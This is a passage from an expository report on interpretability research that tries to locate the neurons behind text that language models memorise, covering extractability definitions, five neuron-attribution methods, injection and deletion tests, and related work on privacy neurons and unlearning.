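# Finding the neurons behind memorised text in language models, and what redundant storage implies

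## Memorised sequences, neurons and what it means to locate one in the other

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, and can then reproduce parts of that writing word for word. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, collected 105 such passages from GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model. The passages included the MIT software licence, Yeats's poem "The Second Coming", a journalist's email address and the digits of pi.

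Recitation of this kind matters for privacy and copyright. It also raises the question of where the text is stored. The network contains a very large set of numbers (its parameters) adjusted during training, and no stored documents, so whatever it retains of a poem must be somewhere in those numbers. Researchers look for the neurons behind memorised text partly out of curiosity and partly in the hope of deleting a passage by switching those neurons off, without retraining the model.

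### What counts as a memorised sequence

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of characters. For example, "159" can be a single token. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token based on these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most likely token, so a given opening always leads to the same continuation. This is convenient for testing recall.

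The test splits a stretch of training text $x = (p, s)$ into a prefix $p$ and a suffix $s$. The usual definition comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string $s$ is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if some prefix $p$ of length $k$ directly precedes $s$ in the training data and the model, given $p$, outputs $s$ under greedy decoding. In the paper's example, a model that has seen "My phone number is 555-6789" outputs the number when given the first four words. Most later work sets both lengths to $k$ and calls a sequence $k$-extractable if the model, given its first $k$ tokens, outputs the next $k$ verbatim, typically with $k = 32$. In this report, "memorised sequence" also covers near-exact reproduction, because several of the experiments tolerate a few wrong characters.

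Verbatim extraction is an all-or-nothing criterion, so even a low error rate per token can make it fail. If a model had each token right with probability 0.98, independently, it would complete a 32-token suffix only about 52% of the time. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) sampled sequences from an existing list of text that is 32-extractable from Pythia, a family of open models, and could not confirm 10 to 20% of them. Only a small fraction of the tokens were wrong, and the researchers suspect tiny numerical differences between hardware and software set-ups. So when a model stops reproducing a sequence exactly, very little may have changed inside it.

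A model's failure to recite a text is also weak evidence that the text is absent from its parameters. Carlini and colleagues' largest model completed 33% of their test sequences when prompted with 50 tokens of context, and the same model completed 65% when prompted with 450. Their sample was weighted towards heavily duplicated text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, assigns to passages from books with those it assigns to similar text it cannot have seen. For some books, a 50-token suffix stood out from the unseen text at a probability as low as $10^{-27}$, or about 0.29 per token on average. Sampling from the model would almost never produce such a passage, but the passage has still left a trace in the parameters.

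Most of the experiments on neurons use Pythia or GPT-2 models, which are small and old by present standards. Researchers have little choice, because they need to know what a model was trained on before they can call its output memorised, and Pythia's training data, the Pile, is public.

### Neurons and the feed-forward sum

These models are transformers, which keep one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position and update it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, which both add their output to the vector. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and the feed-forward layer (also called the MLP) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into next-token probabilities.

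A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. It has a vector of input weights $k_i$ and a vector of output weights $v_i$. When the vector $x$ arrives, the neuron computes an activation $h_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$, where $f$ is a simple nonlinear function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's output is then, apart from a constant term,

$$o = \sum_i h_i v_i .$$

Each neuron $j$ adds a fixed vector $v_j$ to the output $o$, scaled by the neuron's current activation $h_j$. Ablation, which some papers call dropout, means switching off part of the network to see what changes. For a single neuron, it usually means setting $h_j$ to zero, which changes the output to $o - h_j v_j$ and leaves every other term in the sum unchanged.

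Ablating a neuron removes its contribution wherever it would have been active, whether in the target sequence or in any other text the model processes. It also changes the input to later layers, which may change their activations, so the total effect can be larger or smaller than the loss of the neuron's own term in the formula.

The idea of searching for memories among these neurons goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They read $k_i$ as a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, and $v_i$ as a value that raises the probability of the tokens likely to follow that pattern. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, which made their function worth studying. The team sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they retrieved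 the 25 training prefixes that activated it most strongly. Human annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes", and another to passages about television shows.

The evidence on values was weaker. In the upper layers, up to 3.5% of neurons had a value that gave the highest score to the token that followed their strongest trigger. That is far above the chance rate of 0.0004% but still a small minority, and in the lower layers the agreement was close to zero.

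Geva and colleagues' own measurements count against the idea that a single neuron detects "...926" and promotes "535", the next digits of pi. A typical input activated between 10 and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was often a common word such as "the" or "of". If feed-forward layers are a memory, they mostly produce their output by adding up many entries, so researchers looking for the neurons behind a passage should expect to find many.

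The explanation also has to include attention. A feed-forward layer receives only the vector at the current position, so any information it uses about the preceding digits of pi has come through attention heads.

### The digits of pi and the capital of Ireland

Pi is a good test case because a model has few ways to get a suffix right without having stored it. The correct continuation of "3.14159265" is "358979323846...". The digits can't be paraphrased, and no grammar or subject matter narrows down the next one, whereas someone who has never read the MIT licence could still fill in many of its words. Such clues help considerably in ordinary prose. Eichin and colleagues tracked Pythia-1B during training and found that after 10,000 steps, its most likely token was already correct for more than 80% of tokens in sequences that the finished model can recite. The share was roughly half as large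 in comparison sequences that it cannot recite, so the model still predicted many tokens correctly in text it never memorised.

Even one wrong digit counts as an error, and a token such as "159" can be wrong in one digit or in all three. Chang and colleagues therefore count mistakes by character as well as by token. For characters they use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other.

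A language model that produces the digits of pi is much more likely to have stored them than to be computing them. A network could in principle compute pi, as a program can, but this seems far-fetched for a model that must produce each token after one pass through a few dozen layers.

A fact, unlike a memorised sequence, can be prompted in many ways. A question about the capital of Ireland can be worded in dozens of ways and asked in either direction, and a model that has learned that it is Dublin should answer most versions correctly. The answer is a token or two long. Early work on locating knowledge studied such facts and reported small groups of "knowledge neurons" for them. But a model can learn a fact without being able to recite any text that states it, and according to *FictionalQA* (2025), this happens very often. To recite a memorised sequence, a model needs a specific prefix and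 must then get every token of a long continuation right. The neurons that produce "Dublin" need not resemble whatever lets a model recite forty digits in a row, so findings about facts and findings about sequences need separate evidence.

Recalling separate facts and continuing a memorised sequence are different tasks, even when they involve the same material. In *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), a model learns to give the digit at a requested position in pi, such as the 126th, from training answers phrased in several ways ("It's", "That is"). Each digit and its position form a separate fact. A model could learn these facts and still be unable to continue "3.14159265", or it could continue the sequence but be unable to give the digit at a requested position.

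### Recalled text and guessed text

A model can also reproduce training text exactly without having stored it. As a control, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts from the Pile to GPT-2, which had not been trained on the Pile, and to a similarly sized model that had. GPT-2 reproduced about 6% of the 50-token suffixes exactly, compared with 40% for the other model. Its successes were mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases.

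The problem grows with shorter suffixes. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 10-token suffixes from Wikipedia. The model reproduced 7.54% of the suffixes from its training data. It reproduced suffixes from comparable articles it had never seen about 24% as often, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was prediction. Their remedy is to run the same test on matched unseen text every time and count a sequence as memorised only if its score exceeds a threshold set by that text.

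Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the 32-extractable sequences of the Pythia models into three groups. Recitation covers text with at least six copies in the training data, typically licences, liturgy and web-page boilerplate. Reconstruction covers text that follows a repeating or incrementing template, such as a numbered list of hexadecimal codes, which a model can continue correctly even if that list was not in its training data. Recollection covers the rest, which is rare text with no obvious template. Recitation made up most of the memorised text at every model size, while recollection grew from 4.49% of it in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion). The number of copies in the training data doesn't show how many copies the network holds, and a text that occurs a thousand times in the Pile may well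 have a single representation in the model.

In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) asked whether these groups correspond to anything inside the model. For each 64-token sample, they recorded the attention weights, which show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, and trained small image-recognition networks to predict the sample's category from them. If the categories reflected different mechanisms, the classifiers should have told them apart easily. But the worst-recognised of Prashanth and colleagues' categories had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of only 64.7 out of 100. Recollection was the main source of confusion. One Recollection sample, a list of near-identical file paths from a software project, had an attention pattern that looked just like a template's.

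Their replacement divides memorised text into two classes. "Guess" contains templates and any sample whose suffix overlaps heavily with its prefix, and "recall" contains the rest. With non-memorised text as a third category, the score for the worst-recognised category rose to 89.0. Part of the gain comes from having fewer categories to confuse, but after correction for chance the new categories still score about 84, against 53 for the old ones. Dentan and colleagues conclude that models guess a significant proportion of extractable text, and that memorisation after only a few exposures may be an illusion.

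The first conclusion looks solid because the controls with unseen text support it. The second is more doubtful, since the classifiers saw only attention weights, not feed-forward layers, and nobody ran ablations to check that the telltale patterns have a causal role. Eichin and colleagues removed code and repetitive text from their samples and still found a difference between recited and recollected sequences. Training on other data tended to overwrite the recited sequences, which would explain why they need repetition, but mostly left the recollected ones intact. The study had only 32 sequences in each group, and its result concerns how memorisation develops during training, so it does not directly contradict a claim about attention in the finished model. It does make recollection harder to dismiss altogether.

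In a search for neurons, the distinction between guessing and recall matters more than the exact number of categories. The neurons that continue a guessed sequence are presumably those that handle counting, copying or code syntax in general. A method may identify them correctly without finding any stored text, and switching them off would damage the model's handling of every similar list. Pi largely avoids this problem because its digits follow no template, and repeating the same ten symbols over a long run does not make the next digit guessable.

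### Two questions about a located set

Suppose a method identifies two hundred neurons as responsible for a model's recall of the digits of pi. These neurons are the method's located set. We can ask whether they are the ones that produce the recall when the network runs normally, and whether the model could still recall the digits without them.

Ablation provides evidence on both questions but settles neither by itself. If the model can no longer recite the digits, it needed those neurons, but it may also need them for much else. Chang and colleagues therefore exclude the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output) from their search, because every recitation needs them and they aren't specific to pi. If the model still recites the digits, the method may have picked the wrong neurons, or it may have picked the right ones in a network where other parts can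 produce the digits without them. A single ablation cannot distinguish between these cases.

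## Five ways to score neurons for a single memorised sequence

Chang and colleagues compared five methods for choosing which neurons to ablate. Each method takes a model, one memorised sequence and a percentage $k$, and gives every feed-forward neuron an attribution score, which estimates how much the neuron matters to reproducing that sequence. The top $k$% of neurons in each layer form the located set.

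Taking a fixed share of neurons from every layer compensates for a bias in all five methods, which give larger scores to neurons in the bottom layers. A single ranking across the whole model picks hardly any neurons from the upper layers, and Chang and colleagues got mostly worse results when they tried one. But because the fixed share makes every layer contribute the same number of neurons, the distribution of located neurons across layers is not evidence of which layers matter most.

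### The memorisation loss

Three of the five methods start from the memorisation loss, which is the mean negative log-probability of the correct suffix tokens:

$$\ell^{\text{mem}}_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log P_\theta(s_t \mid p, s_{<t}) .$$

$\theta$ denotes the model's parameters and $T$ the number of tokens in the suffix. The model always receives the true preceding tokens, even where its own most likely token is wrong, so one run over the sequence gives all $T$ terms. A loss of zero would mean that the model assigned probability 1 to every token in the suffix.

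For pi, the prefix could be "3.14159265" and the suffix "358979323846". If the model splits the suffix into "358", "979", "323" and "846" and gives these tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.96, the loss is about 0.025. Well-memorised sequences have a loss close to zero, as in this invented example. The Pythia experiments use longer suffixes, of 48 tokens after a 32-token prefix.

### Scoring neurons one at a time

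**Zero-Out** is the most literal of the methods. It ablates one neuron, runs the sequence again, records the rise in loss, restores the neuron and moves on to the next:

$$A(i) = \ell^{\text{mem}}_{\theta \setminus n_i}(x) - \ell^{\text{mem}}_\theta(x) .$$

Suppose that without neuron $i$ the four probabilities for pi become 0.98, 0.60, 0.99 and 0.90. The loss rises to 0.162, and the neuron's score is 0.136. Under greedy decoding the model would still recite all twelve digits, because "979" is still the most likely token at a probability of 0.60. The loss therefore measures damage that a test of verbatim recall would not detect. A neuron whose removal makes the digits more likely gets a negative score.

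GPT2-XL, the model from which Chang and colleagues collected the digits of pi, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, so Zero-Out repeats the calculation 307,200 times. With $k = 0.1$, the located set has about six neurons per layer. Chang and colleagues ablate about 300 of these neurons, leaving out the bottom layer because ablation there damages memorised text indiscriminately.

Zero-Out measures the exact effect of removing a single neuron. However, it requires a lot of computation, and it doesn't measure the effect of removing several neurons together, which is the goal in practice.

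**Activations** needs only one run of the model and no ablation. It scores a neuron by the length of its term $h_i v_i$ in the feed-forward sum, averaged over the positions from which the model predicts the suffix:

$$A(i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |h_{i,t}|\,\lVert v_i \rVert .$$

The formula leaves out the direction of the vector. A neuron can score highly by writing a large vector that has no bearing on the next digit, or one that makes the correct digit less likely. A neuron that is strongly active on all text can also score highly. Activations therefore finds neurons that write large vectors while the model recites pi, which is only loosely related to whether they cause the recitation.

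**Integrated gradients** takes each neuron's effect on the output into account. The ordinary gradient, which measures how fast the correct token's probability changes when an activation changes slightly, works badly for memorised text because the model is already nearly certain. When a probability $P$ depends on an underlying score through a logistic curve, its slope is $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 at $P = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $P = 0.99$. A neuron that contributed a great deal to the model's certainty can therefore have almost no gradient.

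The remedy, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced for a network's inputs, is to start from a neutral baseline and add up the gradients on the way to the real value. For an image the baseline could be a black picture. Chang and colleagues follow earlier work on knowledge neurons and apply the idea to a layer's activations, with zero activation as the baseline. Let $P(z)$ be the probability of the correct token when the layer's activation vector at the current position is $z$. Then

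$$\text{IG}_i(z) = z_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha z)}{\partial z_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

and a neuron's score is the average of this value over the suffix tokens. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the whole layer brightens from nothing to its normal activity, and each neuron collects credit along the way. The credits in a layer add up to $P(z) - P(0)$, the total difference the layer's activity makes. This property has the name completeness. It holds separately in each layer, which is another reason to be wary of ranking neurons from different layers together.

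A program approximates the integral with a sum over a fixed number of steps. Chang and colleagues used 20 steps and found no improvement with up to 300, so the approximation is probably not what limits the method. A more serious limitation is that the formula changes activations only at the position from which the model predicts the next token. If a neuron acts on "3.14" early in the prefix and attention heads later carry its output forward, integrated gradients and Activations both leave that effect out of the neuron's score. Zero-Out and the mask methods can detect this effect because they switch a neuron off at every position.

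### Learning a mask over all the neurons

The remaining two methods come from pruning, which shrinks a network by removing unnecessary parts. They attach a multiplier to every neuron and keep the model's own weights frozen while training determines which multipliers stay high.

In **Slimming**, each activation $h_i$ becomes $m_i h_i$, where the mask value $m_i$ starts at 1 and has to stay between 0 and 1. Training minimises

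$$\ell^{\text{mem}}_\theta(x) + \lambda \sum_{l} \lVert m^l \rVert_1 ,$$

where $m^l$ holds the mask values of layer $l$. The first term, which the method computes with the masks in place, stays low only if the model can still predict the suffix. The second term is an L1 penalty, here simply the sum of all mask values, and it pulls every neuron towards zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A neuron's final mask value is its attribution score.

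An L1 penalty falls by the same amount when one neuron's value drops from 1 to 0.7 as when another's drops from 0.3 to 0, and most neurons end up with values between 0 and 1. But the later ablation either keeps a neuron at full strength or removes it. The model's ability to recite pi with a neuron at 40% strength is a poor guide to what happens when that neuron is removed.

**Hard Concrete** replaces the sum of mask values with a count of the neurons in use. The count penalises a neuron at 0.4 as much as one at 1, so lowering a mask value without reaching zero doesn't reduce the penalty. But a count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and with hundreds of thousands of neurons there are too many on-off combinations to try. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, solved this by making each mask value a random gate and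 penalising the expected number of gates that are not fully closed, which varies smoothly.

Each gate has one learned parameter, $a_i$. At every training step the method draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\hat m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i} + \log a_i\right)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger $a_i$ makes high values more likely. The constant $\beta$ is the temperature. As it approaches zero, the gate turns into a coin flip that is always 0 or 1, and the gradient with respect to $a_i$ is lost. A temperature between 0 and 1 keeps the gradient while pushing most draws towards the two ends.

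So far the gate can come close to 0 or 1 but never reach either. The next step therefore stretches the value to a slightly wider interval, from $\gamma = -0.1$ to $\zeta = 1.1$, and clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1:

$$\bar m_i = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\; \hat m_i(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma)\bigr) .$$

*L$_0$onie* (2022), which applies the same gates to data compression, gives $\beta = 2/3$ as the usual temperature. At this temperature and with $\log a_i = 0$, a draw of $u_i = 0.05$ gives $\hat m_i \approx 0.012$, which stretches to $-0.086$ and clips to exactly 0. A draw of 0.5 gives a half-open gate, and a draw of 0.9 gives a value that stretches to 1.057 and clips to 1. The gate is fully closed about 17% of the time, fully open equally often, and partly open otherwise.

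The probability that a gate is not fully closed has a simple formula, and adding it up over a layer gives the penalty:

$$R(\bar m^l) = \sum_i \sigma\!\left(\log a_i - \beta \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right).$$

With the constants above, each term is $\sigma(\log a_i + 1.6)$. A gate with $\log a_i = 3$ adds 0.99 to the penalty, since it is almost certainly at least partly open, and one with $\log a_i = -3$ adds 0.20. Training minimises the memorisation loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the penalties over all layers.

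In the pi example, the method draws a value for every gate at each step, multiplies the activations by these values, runs "3.14159265" and its continuation through the model, and measures the loss. If a neuron helps produce "979", the loss is higher whenever its gate draws a low value, so the gradient raises $a_i$. If a neuron matters only in poetry, closing its gate doesn't change the loss, and the penalty steadily lowers its $a_i$. By the end, most gates are nearly always open or nearly always closed.

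The attribution score is $\sigma(\log a_i)$. Louizos and colleagues' formula for the final gate also stretches and clips this number. That suits pruning but would leave many neurons tied at exactly 0 or 1. Chang and colleagues leave out the clipping, so they can still rank these neurons.

Both mask methods are sensitive to their settings. For Hard Concrete, these include the temperature, the gates' starting value, the learning rate, the number of training rounds and $\lambda$, all of which Chang and colleagues tuned on five sequences per model. Different settings could plausibly pick out different neurons for the same digits, so a list of neurons from a single run calls for some caution.

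### What each method costs

Chang and colleagues timed the methods on one sequence memorised by Pythia-6.9B, using a single graphics processor:

| Method | How it judges neurons | Time per sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | singly | about 0.3 seconds |
| Slimming | together | about 12 seconds |
| Hard Concrete | together | about 1 minute |
| Integrated gradients | singly | about 43 minutes |
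| Zero-Out | singly | about 8.5 hours |

The methods differ in how often they have to run the model. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, so Zero-Out has to test 524,288 ablations. Integrated gradients needs about 31,000 gradients, one for each combination of layer, suffix token and step. A mask method gets a gradient for every neuron in the model from each training step, and it needs comparatively few steps. Zero-Out would have taken about six months for all of the roughly 500 sequences, and Chang and colleagues left it out for this model.

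### Judging neurons singly or together

Hard Concrete is more accurate than the slowest method and takes a small fraction of the time, even though the slowest method performs real ablations and the others only approximate them. Chang and colleagues say this is because masks score neurons together.

A located set contains hundreds of neurons, and their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Suppose an early neuron activates a later one, which supplies "979". Removing either neuron destroys the token, so Zero-Out credits each with the full effect, even though removing both does no more harm than removing one. Zero-Out also underrates a neuron that has a backup, giving it a score near zero because the loss hardly changes when only that neuron is removed. Integrated gradients partly departs from this single-neuron approach by scaling down a whole layer at once, but it doesn't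 scale down the other layers.

With a mask, the gradient for each gate depends on which other gates are open at the time. As training closes more gates, recitation depends more on the remaining neurons, so the final mask describes the neurons as a group rather than the effect of each one alone.

The training objective rewards a mask for preserving recall with as few neurons as possible. It therefore looks for a sufficient set, meaning neurons that can produce the recall when the other candidates are switched off. Chang and colleagues then use the scores to choose a removal set, meaning neurons whose joint ablation stops the recall. They ablate the highest-scoring neurons and leave all the others on. A good sufficient set is not necessarily a good removal set.

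A set of neurons sufficient to produce a memorised sequence may not be the right set to remove. Any set sufficient to produce the digits of pi would include neurons that handle numerals in general, but these are poor candidates for removal because the model also uses them for other strings of numbers. And if two groups of neurons could each produce the digits, the penalty would favour keeping only one, and ablating that group would leave the other in place.

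The located set may also be only part of the sufficient set, because the percentage $k$ is fixed in advance, regardless of how many gates remain open after training. Chang and colleagues do not run the model on the located neurons alone, which would show whether they are sufficient. Ablating the neurons that masks select does erase more of the target sequence than ablating those with the best individual scores. The two kinds of set evidently overlap enough to be useful, but this is an empirical result, and the objective gives no reason to expect it.

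### Training a mask to break recall

The mismatch disappears if the mask is trained for removal in the first place. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, did this for personal data such as names and email addresses. They used the same Hard Concrete gates but reversed the objective. One loss is the log-probability of the personal tokens,

$$\mathcal{L}_m = \sum_{i} \log P(x_{p+i} \mid x_{<p+i}) ,$$

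where $x_p$ is the point at which the personal data starts. Minimising it makes those tokens unlikely. A second loss is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the training text, and it protects everything else. Training switches between the two, and a penalty on the number of closed gates keeps the set of ablated neurons small.

The second loss fills a gap in the five formulas above. They use only the target sequence, so nothing in them favours neurons specific to pi over neurons the model needs for every number.

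Chen and colleagues tested two GPT-Neo models, with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on company emails and court judgments. In the court data, they had to ablate about 3.5% of neurons to bring recall of personal data close to zero, but accuracy on other text began to fall at 2%. Their compromise cut the larger model's accuracy on personal data in the judgments from 63.3% to 20.0%, and its accuracy on other text from 80.0% to 74.7%. In the smaller model, accuracy on other text fell from 59.1% to 50.2%. In their summary, they describe performance as unaffected, which understates these losses.

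It is also unclear how much of this is stored text. Chen and colleagues trained masks for whole categories of personal data. Two masks for different sets of dates shared most of their neurons, while masks for different categories shared fewer, as one would expect if the masks had found neurons for producing dates in general. After ablation, the model repeated a name from the prompt instead of giving the right one, and wrote "the" where a witness's initials belonged. A mask trained to raise the loss on names can do so by making the model worse at names in general. Evidence that those neurons stored a particular person's details would require the model to still get other people's details right after ablation.

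### Cheaper gradients and sparse circuits

More recent work has improved the scores. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) started from activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on a slightly different prompt and measures the change in output. Like Zero-Out, patching is accurate but slow. The standard shortcut estimates the result by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. They compared this shortcut with real patching in GPT-2 Large, using 100 pairs of prompts about who gave something to whom. The shortcut failed for the outputs of feed-forward layers, where its correlation with patching was only 0.006.

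Their own method keeps the shortcut's form but replaces the gradient with a steadier coefficient. The forward pass is unchanged. The backward pass treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the scaling inside each nonlinear function as constants, which keeps noise from these parts out of the calculation. Where a layer multiplies two signals $a$ and $b$, multiplying each signal by its gradient and adding the results gives $2ab$, twice the true output, so the method halves it. The correlation with real patching rose to 0.956.

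Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied this rule to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, where "The parents" calls for "are" and "The parent" for "is". They scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept those with the highest scores as the circuit $C$, and tested it on 40 new pairs. The measure $m$ is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two verb forms. When they ablated a neuron, they set it to its average activation and not to zero. Two ratios then describe the circuit:

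$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

$M$ is the whole model, $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate neuron ablated, and $\overline{C}$ is everything outside the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, which makes it a sufficient set, and a completeness of 0, which makes it a removal set. This completeness is different from the integrated gradients property of the same name.

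A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both. Finding it took one backward pass through the model per example, compared with ten for integrated gradients, which also needed more neurons to match it. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of plain neurons were just as small as those made with sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to re-express a model's activity in cleaner units. Many researchers had used sparse autoencoders because they assumed that single neurons were too muddled for this kind of analysis.

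This makes a small located set of neurons for pi more believable, but it doesn't tell us how small. Agreement is a choice between two verb forms, and the paired sentences differ in little besides grammatical number, so most of what the model does to produce English cancels out when they are compared. Reciting pi means picking the right token from tens of thousands, dozens of times in a row. Arora and colleagues did not test memorised text, although their method also works without paired sentences and would be easy to try.

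In a second set of experiments, on questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, they removed 12 neurons from the results by hand. These neurons had turned up in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions, apparently because they are always active. A search on pi alone could not have exposed them. To find them, one would have to run the same search on unrelated text and remove the neurons that appear in both lists.

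All of these methods examine a finished model. Eichin and colleagues instead score parameters by how they contributed to the model memorising a sequence during training. For each training update, they accumulate the gradient of the sequence's loss along the path from the old parameters to the new ones, much as integrated gradients does along a path of activations. If $\Phi$ is the accumulated gradient and $u$ is one component of the update, that component's influence on the loss is $-\Phi \cdot u$, which splits exactly into a share for every parameter. They removed memorisation from the finished model by intervening on a small set of parameters that had been influential early in training. Most of these parameters were in the lower layers, and they included both feed-forward weights and attention weights, the latter of which the five methods never consider. The method needs saved copies of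 the model from throughout its training. Pythia provides these but not the optimiser's internal state, so Eichin and colleagues had to simulate the updates.

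## Testing whether the located neurons hold the sequence

An attribution score is only a prediction that a neuron matters for a sequence. Chang and colleagues built two tests of such predictions. In the injection test, they train a new sentence into neurons they have chosen, so they know which ones a method should find. In the deletion test, they take text that a model memorised during ordinary training, ablate the neurons a method picks, and measure how much of the text the model still gets right.

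### Planting a sentence in known neurons

The injection test uses 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data was collected, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, the researchers take a fresh copy of the model and randomly choose 1% or 0.1% of its feed-forward output vectors. They train only those vectors on the sentence until the average loss per token falls below 0.05. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 for each correct token, so the model needs only the first token as a prefix to reproduce the rest.

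Each output vector belongs to one neuron, so the correct answers are the neurons whose vectors were trained. Recall is the percentage of these neurons that a method locates. In the table, the first number in each cell is recall when the method picks the same percentage of neurons as the researchers trained, and the second is recall when it picks five times as many.

| Method | GPT2-XL, 1% trained | GPT2-XL, 0.1% trained | Pythia-6.9B, 1% trained | Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% trained |
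|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.7 / 48.1 | 47.5 / 68.0 | 36.8 / 76.4 | 46.4 / 82.3 |
| Slimming | 19.3 / 41.1 | 35.4 / 69.5 | 39.9 / 66.5 | 48.5 / 71.0 |
| Zero-Out | 4.1 / 13.7 | 14.3 / 31.9 | not run | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 4.3 / 13.3 | 13.8 / 29.7 | 12.8 / 27.2 | 29.3 / 39.6 |
| Activations | 2.1 / 12.0 | 7.5 / 30.6 | 7.9 / 27.3 | 34.0 / 59.5 |
| Random choice | 1.0 / 5.0 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 1.0 / 5.0 | 0.1 / 0.5 |

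Every method did far better than chance, and the two mask methods, Hard Concrete and Slimming, did best. Hard Concrete significantly beat integrated gradients in 23 of 24 comparisons, and Slimming did in all 24. The smallest model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, was much easier to search. With 0.1% of its vectors trained and the larger set of located neurons, every method except Activations found at least 84% of the right neurons. The results for that model barely changed when Chang and colleagues doubled the number of sentences or chose different vectors.

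The researchers describe Activations as the weakest method, but in the Pythia models with 0.1% of vectors trained, it comfortably beats integrated gradients. This may be because a few vectors can hold a whole sentence only by growing long, and the Activations score includes vector length. This is a guess, as they don't report vector lengths.

A method can have high recall and still pick many wrong neurons. With 0.1% of vectors trained in GPT2-XL, the larger located set has about 1,500 neurons. Hard Concrete's 68% recall means that around 210 of these are correct, and the other six in seven are neurons the researchers did not train. The test is also slightly unfair to the smaller located sets. The researchers scatter the trained vectors at random over the layers, whereas each method must pick the same number of neurons from every layer. Some layers hold more than their share of trained vectors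 by chance, so even a perfect method would reach only about 80% recall in GPT2-XL.

The list of correct answers is open to doubt because it assumes that the model uses every vector the researchers train, which they concede is not guaranteed. In the 1% setting, a single sentence in GPT2-XL gets 3,072 vectors of 1,600 numbers each, or nearly five million numbers, which is surely more than it needs. If some of these vectors contribute nothing, a method that correctly leaves them out gets a lower recall score. The 0.1% setting partly addresses this problem because it leaves the model fewer vectors to spare. Recall is indeed higher there for every method in every model, even though random choice does ten times worse.

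The frozen part of the network still handles grammar, spelling and whatever else the sentence requires, and a trained vector has an effect only when frozen input weights activate its neuron. Some untrained neurons must therefore be necessary for the recitation. Picking one of them counts as an error, even though it may be a good choice.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) criticise the injection for training on one sentence without any ordinary text. They instead continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with profiles of 1,200 invented people. The ordinary text updates all the weights. The profiles are divided into six groups, and each group's text updates only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights assigned to that group. A classifier trained to recognise these weights scored 0.485, against 0.438 for guessing,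 so the procedure leaves little trace that a localisation method could exploit.

Boglioni and colleagues tested unlearning methods, which change a model's weights to remove information, rather than the five scoring methods. They scored how closely the weights each method changed matched the weights that held the information, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, but it suppressed the addresses nearly as well as a method that was given the correct weights in advance, which scored 0.915. When the researchers then trained the models on other personal data, the fewest addresses resurfaced in the model whose edits had stayed within the correct weights. These tests used facts that the model gives in answer to questions, and recitation may behave differently. Still, a model can evidently stop producing information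 while the weights that hold it remain largely unchanged.

### Editing a fact where it is not stored

There is no list of correct neurons for text that a model memorised on its own. Many studies have instead supported their claims by editing the located parts and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as intended. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed that a successful edit is very little evidence that the right parts were located.

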